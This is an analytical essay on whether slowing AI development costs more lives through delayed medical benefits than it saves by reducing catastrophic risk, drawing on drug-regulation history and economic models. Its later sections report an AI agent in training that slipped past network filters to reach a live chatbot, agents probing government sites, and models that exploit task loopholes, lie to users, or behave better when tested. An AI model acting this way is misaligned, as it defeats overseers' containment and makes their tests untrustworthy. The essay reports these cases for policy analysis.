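The slowdown causes three million deaths in total, the same as the number of lives AI would eventually save each year. This total doesn't depend on how quickly the benefits build up, because the extra deaths in any year equal that year's increase in the number of lives saved, and these increases add up to three million.

In the example, the slowdown causes no deaths until eight years after it. Most people who die during the slowdown would have died anyway, and some of the people it harms are still healthy when it begins. An 80-year-old is therefore less likely to be harmed than Barnett's and Bostrom's calculations suggest, because both assume that the benefits arrive as soon as AI does.

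Progress may also catch up. If researchers in the example made up the lost year by 2037, the slowdown would cost two million lives instead of three. They might do so if governments used the delay to expand trials, or if the later drugs came from better models and failed less often. A rough formula covers all these cases:

extra deaths ≈ D × s × r

Here D is the number of deaths that AI would eventually prevent each year, s is the delay to AI in years, and r is the share of that delay that reaches patients. r is 1 if the whole delay reaches them, and 0.5 if a queue or later catching up absorbs half of it. A "prevented" death is a postponed one, and the formula doesn't count how many years each person gains.

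D might be low if AI improved diagnosis but produced no new cures. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, repeats the figure Newton cited, that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 Americans a year. If half of these people die and AI could save a quarter of those, it would prevent about 100,000 deaths a year in the United States. Rich countries have about four times the US population, so the same rate would prevent about 400,000 deaths a year across them. Earlier detection of cancer might prevent another 100,000, about a seventh of the 0.7 million deaths a year that *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* attributes to breast cancer alone. This gives a D of 500,000.

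For a high value of D, we can assume Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases. Of the 62 million annual deaths, about five million are of children under five, most of whom could be saved with existing treatments. Injuries cause more than four million others. If AI prevented three-quarters of the remaining deaths and everyone in the world got the new treatments, D would be about 40 million.

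The table applies both values to several slowdowns, assuming that medical benefits reach patients later by the full length of the delay. The delays for the six-week postponement and the waiting period come from Lifland's projections.

| Slowdown | Delay to AI | Extra deaths, low D | Extra deaths, high D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining | 2–3 days | About 3,400 | About 270,000 |
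| Waiting period of 60–90 days for each model improvement | About 4 months | About 170,000 | About 13 million |
| One-year delay | 1 year | 500,000 | 40 million |
| Ten-year moratorium | 10 years | 5 million | 400 million |

The high figures are 80 times the low ones, so the number of deaths depends far more on what AI can do for medicine than on whether a waiting period delays AI by two months or five. Both columns are probably too high for measures that only slow frontier models. Hospitals could use existing models to achieve much of the low D, in which case r would be close to zero for those lives.

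### Evidence from screening and diagnosis

The best trial so far is the Swedish breast cancer screening trial that Newton cited. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In the AI group, software sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas.

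The main outcome was the rate of "interval" cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening. It was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI. The AI group's rate was 12% lower, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers set out to show that AI was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and they did. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with the same rate of false alarms.

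These are good results, but we can't convert them into lives saved. As Sánchez notes, the researchers did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how often AI found tumours that would never have caused harm. Even if AI reduces interval cancers by 12%, that is about one fewer case for every 5,000 women screened.

The trial used Transpara rather than a frontier model. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes Transpara as a convolutional neural network, a type of AI common in image recognition. Improving such software doesn't always help with the hardest cases. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the version in the Swedish trial. The share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%.

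Diagnosis from a patient's whole history depends much more on general models. In October 2026, Microsoft published results for a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist doctors who could consult reference materials. On more ordinary emergency cases, it scored 80% and the doctors scored 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

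According to *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and the best results came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The article adds that hospitals would normally give such difficult cases to specialists, whom Microsoft left out of the comparison. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the test did not establish any effect on patients' health, though Microsoft plans a hospital study.

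In another study, closer to real practice, researchers at Harvard Medical School and a Boston hospital gave an OpenAI reasoning model the records of emergency patients. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). In one case, it correctly suspected that a patient's history of lupus explained his symptoms.

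A good diagnosis from an AI model helps a patient only if it changes what the doctor does. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4, a much older model, scored 76% on written cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, yet the doctors hardly benefited from having it. If this also happens with newer models, training doctors to use the existing ones could save more lives over the next few years than releasing a new one.

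### Drugs that AI helped to design

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval by the autumn of 2026. AIAIAI.FYI lists three that have come close or reached Phase 3:

| Drug | Disease | Progress | AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Phase 3 complete; FDA decision due in early 2027 | Machine learning with physics-based simulation |
| Rentosertib | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs | Phase 3 began in September 2026; main results due in October 2029 | Generative AI proposed both the target and the molecule |
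| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Two Phase 3 trials; main results due in late 2028 to early 2029 | AI optimized an antibody for a particular target |

In the two main trials of zasocitinib, 69–71% of psoriasis patients taking the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% of those on a placebo. But psoriasis rarely kills anyone, and the company that discovered the drug doesn't want people to call it the first AI drug.

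Rentosertib is more relevant to the number of deaths, because it is meant to treat pulmonary fibrosis, which is usually fatal. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres in those on the highest dose and fell by 20 in those on the placebo. The new trial will follow about 320 patients for a year. A lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the new trial began, if all goes well.

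Other drugs have failed. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, mentions a treatment for the nerve disease ALS that did not get beyond an early trial. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reports that the drug company Recursion found its drug for a disorder of the brain's blood vessels was safe, but saw little evidence that it worked. Bilodeau also notes that AI drugs have done better than others in Phase 1 but may lose this advantage later. That would fit Koller's view, since a well-designed molecule is more likely to be safe but still won't work if it acts on the wrong part of the disease.

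*AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) quotes the scientific review that Shaywitz co-wrote, which calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". Investors have put more than $40 billion into the field this decade. The reporters conclude that people who say a slowdown would delay life-saving medicines have offered rhetoric instead of results.

This is too quick, because drugs take so long to reach patients that the results of 2026 mainly reflect the AI of several years ago. Researchers identified zasocitinib, for example, in 2020. These drugs don't show that current models will do little for medicine, but they don't support a forecast that AI will soon cure most diseases either. A slowdown now would not delay their trials, since companies designed them before today's frontier models existed.

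### Cures in five to ten years

For Amodei's September 2026 forecast to hold, most major diseases would have to be curable by some time between 2031 and 2036. He says a drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline. At that pace, researchers would have to find the cures by about 2029 to meet even the later date. A drug that has not yet entered the pipeline could meet the earlier date only if trials and reviews became much faster.

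Optimists expect this. If AI could predict reliably how a drug would affect people, regulators might accept smaller trials or skip some stages. The hundreds of millions of artificial researchers that Piper imagines could work on manufacturing and distribution as well as discovery. And testing a cure that prevented nearly every death from a disease would take a far smaller trial than testing a drug that prevented one death in ten.

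Koller also thinks AI will eventually transform medicine, and that trials could be faster if doctors learned to measure biomarkers, early changes in the body that show whether a treatment is working. But researchers first have to prove that a biomarker predicts the outcomes patients care about, which means following many patients until those outcomes are known. Jack Scannell, who studies the productivity of drug research, points out that companies have too little reason to pay for this work because it also helps their competitors. Governments and charities could pay for it during a slowdown, as one way to reduce r.

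Some deaths, including most deaths of young children, could be prevented without any new discovery. Tuberculosis also still kills more than a million people a year, although antibiotics can usually cure it. Better AI won't save these people unless it makes treatment cheaper, helps health workers reach them or makes their countries richer. It may do all three, but more money could save many of them now. This is why the high D leaves out the deaths of young children.

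Amodei's forecast could still be right if he means only that AI will find the cures, but the high value of D also requires everyone to have received them.

### Medical AI without new frontier models

This evidence gives some support to Newton's proposal to exempt medicine from a slowdown. The mammography software and the drugs now in late trials came from specialised methods, and hospitals could adopt the best diagnostic systems using models that companies have already released.

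Barnett would answer that these are the smaller gains, because he expects most cures to come from general-purpose agents. The Microsoft results fit this view, since the system improved as general models did. The gaps in Koller's account fit it too, because for most diseases someone has to decide what to measure and then interpret messy results, which is closer to a general researcher's work than to predicting a protein's shape.

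Part of this disagreement comes from using two different values of D. An exemption would protect most of the lives in the low estimate but, if Barnett is right, few of those in the high one. So people who think slowing frontier models would do little harm to medicine and people who think it would cause tens of millions of deaths may both be reasoning correctly from different forecasts.

An exemption also has risks. A model that is as good with viral genomes as chatbots are with language could help design vaccines, but it could also help someone design a virus. Amodei wants governments to be able to block a release over any of four dangers, including biological weapons. A sensible exemption would cover a breast-screening tool automatically but require safety tests for a model that can design viruses, even if its makers intended it for medicine.

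### Drug regulation and the drug lag

Governments have delayed new medicines for safety's sake for decades, so economists have been able to estimate how many people die as a result. The modern American rules date from 1962, when Congress required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. Congress acted after Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe malformations in thousands of children in other countries.

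The number of new drugs each year fell by more than half after the law changed. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman concluded that patients lost more from the good drugs that never arrived than they gained from avoiding bad ones. Around the same time, the pharmacologist William Wardell found that many drugs became available in Britain years before they did in the United States, a delay that became known as the drug lag. But new drugs also became rarer in Britain, which had not passed the same law, so some of the American decline probably had other causes. For example, chemists may have already found the easier drugs.

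Later researchers compared the deaths on each side. Dale Gieringer estimated in 1985 that delays at the FDA caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths a decade, while its extra caution prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties. His article appeared in a journal of the Cato Institute, which favours less regulation, and his wide range shows how uncertain the estimate was. Tomas Philipson and colleagues studied a 1992 law under which companies pay fees so that the FDA can review their drugs faster. They estimated in 2005 that the faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had caused the loss of at most about 56,000.

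Regulators might plausibly be too slow because newspapers can find the victims of a bad drug and blame the FDA, while the people who die waiting for a good drug are harder to identify. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) calls these unseen deaths an "invisible graveyard". A politician deciding whether to slow AI might instead have an incentive to move too fast if a catastrophe still seemed remote and voters were impatient for cures, so we can't assume that AI policy will err in the same direction.

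### How cautious should a drug trial be?

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, ask how strong the evidence for a drug should be before regulators approve it. The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass its trial. A stricter standard lets fewer useless drugs through, but it also means rejecting more good ones or running larger trials, which take longer. The best standard is the one with the lowest expected loss to patients.

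In an earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) measure a disease's severity from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death), based on how many patients die of it and how badly it disables the others. Wrongly rejecting a good drug harms each patient by that amount. Wrongly approving a useless drug harms each patient by 0.07, an estimate of the harm from side effects. They assume that a new drug is as likely to work as not, and that each additional participant in a trial delays a good drug slightly for everyone. With 1,000 patients in each half of the trial, this delay does 4% as much harm as rejecting the drug.

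| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

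For pancreatic cancer, rejecting a good drug is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one, so the FDA should accept much weaker evidence. For prostate cancer, rejecting a good drug is slightly less bad than approving a useless one, and the FDA's usual standard is not strict enough. The 2019 version of the paper gives similar optimal false-positive rates, 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

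The article in FEE objects that the analysis takes the supply of new drugs as fixed. Strict standards require larger trials, which cost more, so they also discourage companies from developing drugs. But if regulators approved more than a quarter of ineffective pancreatic cancer drugs, companies might submit more drugs they had little reason to think would work. The assumption that half of all candidates work would then be much too optimistic.

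The FDA has since drafted guidance on Bayesian trials that would let researchers formally include what they already know about a drug, as *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) explains. This could make some trials smaller, but it is not the same as accepting weaker evidence for deadlier diseases.

### Faster COVID-19 vaccines

Discovery can take up very little of the time needed to develop a vaccine. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published in January 2020. The first human trial began in March, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only those first few days.

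It also shows that governments can shorten the rest. They paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and companies ran stages of testing at the same time. But the final trials were quick partly because so many people were catching the virus that researchers soon had enough cases to compare. Cases would not build up that quickly in a trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease.

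In March 2020, Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed going faster still, in *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*. Researchers would vaccinate young, healthy volunteers and then deliberately infect them, instead of waiting for people to catch the virus by chance. Supporters argued that the volunteers would face a small risk that they had chosen, and that every month saved could prevent many deaths. Critics replied that doctors had no reliable treatment if a volunteer became seriously ill, and that results from the young might not apply to the old. Regulators would still need safety data from thousands of people. Researchers in Britain infected 36 volunteers in 2021, and none became seriously ill, but several vaccines were already in use by then.

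Oliver Watson and colleagues later estimated that vaccines prevented about 19.8 million deaths in their first year, an average of 1.65 million a month. Approval a month earlier would not necessarily have saved 1.65 million people, because factories could make only a limited number of doses at first and people in many poor countries waited much longer than people in rich ones. Earlier approval would have helped most if production had also started earlier.

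Regulators can also cause delay by applying the wrong standard. During the pandemic, Marginal Revolution criticised the FDA for holding back cheap 15-minute home tests because they were less sensitive than laboratory tests. It argued that the home tests were better at showing whether someone was infectious, which is what schools and workplaces needed to know. AI regulators could make a similar mistake if they held a breast-screening tool to standards meant for a system that can write computer viruses.

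### From drugs to AI

Drug regulation supports the claims that caution can kill and that its victims are easy to overlook. It also shows that people can estimate the harm from a delay, and that the right amount of caution depends on how bad the disease is and what other treatments exist. On this reasoning, a government that slows AI should be most willing to make exceptions for dying patients who have nothing else to try.

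The numbers themselves don't carry over to AI. A bad drug harms the patients who take it, usually with their consent, and regulators can withdraw it. In Montazerhodjat and Lo's calculation, that harm is 0.07 per patient. If an AI system killed everyone, the harm would be 1 for each of 8.2 billion people, including those who never needed a cure. Even a small chance of that happening could outweigh the benefits of many good drugs.

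Regulators also know from experience roughly how often drugs fail and how much harm they do, whereas nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence. A drug trial produces evidence about the drug, but slowing AI for a year leaves it as dangerous as before unless people use the time to make it safer.

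## How much danger would a slowdown remove?

A one-year delay to AI would lead to 500,000 deaths on the low estimate and 40 million on the high one. Someone who counts only lives should accept the delay if it lowers the risk of AI killing everyone by more than 0.006 percentage points on the low estimate, or 0.5 points on the high one. If it lowers the risk by less, the benefits of AI are a good reason to hurry. The case for speed therefore depends on how much safer AI would become during the delay, and people disagree even about what makes it safer.

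### Research before release and experience in use

Barnett expects AI to become safe through use, as aircraft and anaesthetics did, and thinks a halt would mostly interrupt this process. His evidence from AI is that language models have become better at doing what users want and following safety guidelines over several years of rapid development. He considers this good behaviour genuine because he can find almost no argument against it except that deception is logically possible.

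The improvement is real, but it doesn't show that use was the cause, since companies also did safety research over the same years. Models are also less reliable than Barnett suggests. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that people can still easily word requests to make a model do what its developer tried to prevent. Models also exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' best efforts. The group works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt, and expects much harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. In that case, the safety research would have to be done before such systems are built.

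However, showing that current methods are inadequate doesn't show that more time would produce adequate ones. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades. If they are right about how hard the problem is, a delay of a year or two may remove very little of the danger.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. People would keep gaining experience with current models during a pause in training new ones. If companies instead replaced their models every few weeks, users would have little chance to discover one model's faults before a stronger one arrived. Someone who agrees with Barnett could therefore favour longer intervals between models, though not a complete halt. *Pausing AI is progress* adds that a pause would free developers from the market pressure to build superhuman AI first. That would only work if their rivals paused too.

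### An early pause or a late one

If researchers need to study the dangerous system itself, the timing of a pause matters as well as its length, so Bostrom favours a short pause just after that system exists. Before then, researchers can develop theories and study weaker systems, but they don't know which algorithms the dangerous one will use. Once it exists, they can run it in a closed environment and look for ways it fails, though progress would slow after they had solved the easiest problems.

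At the rates Bostrom assumes, a 1.3-year pause at this point would roughly halve the risk. Amodei's view that nobody could have used a pause well in 2023 fits this account, but neither he nor Bostrom has measured how quickly safety research progresses at different stages.

The obvious danger is that nobody stops in time. According to *Stop AI now*, the heads of AI companies probably won't be able to pause at the critical moment, even if they see that a model is dangerous. By then the model might have escaped, or no one might be in control of the whole process.

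Competition also makes a late pause harder. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use up its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he says that any lead is now only a few months. On his assumptions, the first four months of a pause would still remove about a third of the risk, provided the company recognised when to begin. Anyone who wants to pause late therefore has reason to prepare in advance both the tests for when to pause and the means of stopping.

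### Ways a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could have bad effects besides delaying the benefits of AI. Some would waste effort, as when companies fill in forms without making anything safer. Others are political. For example, if campaigners warn of a catastrophe and none happens, people may ignore their next warning. The most serious would leave AI in more dangerous hands, make its later progress more sudden, or lose its benefits permanently.

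A slowdown could shift work to less careful developers. If one country stops, companies elsewhere may continue, and governments that sign a treaty may cheat. To address this, Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computer operations, about a quarter of what it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Inspectors would track AI chips, and nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

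This is a good answer for frontier training as long as that training takes thousands of specialised chips, but it doesn't help a country that stops alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the two countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years.

Progress could also be more sudden after a pause. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, developers could train far stronger models as soon as it ended, and the world would have had no practice with the models in between. Supporters of a pause can reply that it should cover these improvements as well. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better algorithms and use interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the rule. Enforcing it seems much harder than counting chips, because a small group can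 work on an idea without a data centre.

Finally, a temporary pause could become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who balks at cold water. When the launch date comes, people may think "not today", and think the same on every later date. He also fears that enforcing a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism.

Scher and colleagues concede that their plan carries some authoritarian risk, but think the present course carries more. Governments already control nuclear material without watching every citizen, and they could probably control large data centres in a similar way. But if dangerous AI ever ran on home computers, enforcement would be far more intrusive. The plan also has no fixed end date and would last until developers could proceed safely. To answer Bostrom's worry, a treaty would have to specify what evidence of safety would be enough to lift the restrictions.

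### Economic models of the best pace

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how fast society should adopt a technology when nobody knows how dangerous it is but society can learn about its risks over time. They find that society should adopt it gradually, because it may be hard to switch back if the harms turn out to be serious.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) call this learning by waiting and combine it with learning by doing, where people find out about a technology by scaling it up. In their model, the technology is either good or bad, and nobody can reverse a step a company has taken. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it may care too little about harm to others or gain more than others from success.

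The regulator's best rule is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator caps how far the company may go at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, and it adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. A company that stays below the cap presumably has a reason for caution, and the public also benefits from that caution. Within the model's assumptions, this rule gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company knows or wants. It is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

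This supports limits that change with the evidence rather than a pause of fixed length, but it doesn't establish how tight those limits should be. It also assumes that the regulator wants what is best for society. In an extension where waiting gives people time to make the technology safer, Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that making it safer is harder, or at least no easier, at larger scales, which is close to the opposite of what Bostrom expects.

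In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) focuses on how productive safety research is. He models a company that divides its computing power between customers, research into stronger models and safety research. He assumes that running a model creates danger that grows every month, and that each step to a stronger model adds danger that doesn't depend on how quickly the company takes it. Waiting another month is worthwhile if the safety knowledge gained reduces the danger still ahead by more than running the current model for that month adds.

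Gan takes his main figures from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project. The group estimates that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts at nearly everything, and that there would be a 75% chance of humans permanently losing control. Gan notes that AI researchers give much lower risks in surveys, with medians of 5–10%. The group also judges that strict safety rules would reduce the 75% to about 40%. Gan assumes that a one-year pause at the start would have the same effect, which implies that a month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger.

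That figure is a judgment by people who want a slowdown, so the model can't tell us what a year of research really achieves. It can show how much depends on the answer. Suppose the risk is 20%, and ignore any danger during the wait:

| Productivity of safety research | Fall in risk from one year's delay |
|---|---|
| As Gan assumes | About 12 percentage points |
| A tenth of that | 1.8 points |
| A hundredth of that | 0.2 points |

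At the actual death rate, Bostrom's waiting rule requires the risk to fall by about half a percentage point. The delay would therefore be worthwhile even if safety research were only about 3% as productive as Gan assumes. But if safety research achieves nothing, strict limits on capability research would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points in Gan's scenario, because people would spend longer with each dangerous model.

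Gan also asks when a regulator can promise both that the risk from each company stays below about 1.6% a month and that no advance arrives more than a year late. No policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes. At 69%, both promises can be kept if the company spends a year using all its computing power for safety research and then develops stronger models at the usual speed. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so developing the models takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety.

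The plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, but customers get no service for two and a half years. If those customers included hospitals, patients would lose tools they already rely on, and taking those away is much harder to justify than delaying new ones. If the regulator could be sure that research was as productive as Gan assumes, customers could lose only 4.1% of the value of five years' services under a different plan, compared with 13%.

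Gan's results on timing only partly agree with Bostrom's. The table shows the risk left by a one-year pause in which the company moves its capability research to safety, starting from a risk of 75%:

| Safety research by the end of the 18 months | Early knowledge that still helps with the strongest models | Best time to pause | Risk after pausing at once | Risk after pausing at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
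| As productive as at the start | All | At once | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as productive | All | At once | 15% | 15% |
| As productive as at the start | Half | Month 2 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as productive | Half | Month 9 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting for a better system to study helps noticeably only if early knowledge also goes out of date, and even then the gain is small. Gan and Bostrom disagree partly because Gan assumes the company keeps running its dangerous AI during the pause, while Bostrom imagines a pause before wide use. Gan's "at once" also means as soon as AI can fully automate software engineering, which is later than it sounds. Both models are compatible with moving quickly until that point and then pausing.

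But a company that waited much longer could easily miss its chance. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. He also finds that the sudden progress Bostrom fears after a pause would not necessarily increase the risk, because a company that moves faster spends less time with each dangerous model. This would not hold if rushing made each step more dangerous, which seems quite likely.

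### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent doing a search task in training found a gap in the company's network filters and reached a public chatbot. It was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped that training run. It later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company admitted that its safety case, the argument for why the work was safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

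OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, with offline environments and stronger controls against unauthorised access, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

The wider halt was probably shorter than 11 days. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates it to just after OpenAI's 25 September disclosures about its agents' behaviour on government websites. It was the company's second halt in three months. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold for longer. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

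These pauses show that a leading company can stop its most valuable work and later resume it, so a short pause need not become permanent. They also give some support to each account of safety. OpenAI found the gap by running the system, as Barnett would expect, but it did so during training and fixed the problem before release.

They are very weak evidence of what a year's pause would achieve. OpenAI had a known fault to repair and could test whether the repair worked. Blocking a route to the internet doesn't make a model less inclined to look for another one, and nobody knows how long changing that tendency would take. The pause was also too short for rivals to overtake the company or for researchers to move elsewhere. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again, which suggests even the company doesn't think it has solved the underlying problem.

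### Measuring what a year buys

Gan concludes that regulators most need to know how much safety research reduces the danger and how well its results carry over to stronger models. Nobody has measured either, but developers and outside evaluators could start with some fairly simple experiments:

- Train copies of one model with the safety methods of different years, and count how often each copy deceives users or tries to get around its restrictions. Since the copies are equally capable, the difference shows what the research of those years achieved.
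- Apply methods developed on an older model to its successor and see how much of the improvement survives. If most of it does, the case for an early pause is stronger.
- Record whether testers or users discover each serious fault. If users discover most of them, Barnett is probably right that a long pause before release would achieve little.
- Give some safety teams, chosen at random, much more computing power. Gan assumes that using twenty times as much of it for safety would make research only 2.7 times as fast, so extra computing power may be a poor substitute for time.

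A company could run the first experiment before and after its next pause and publish the results. The experiment would still measure failures that people survive, and a model might behave better in a test than outside one. Evaluators would have to judge what a fall in small failures means for the risk of a catastrophe. They could test their judgment by forecasting how often each new model will escape its restrictions and comparing the forecasts with what happens.
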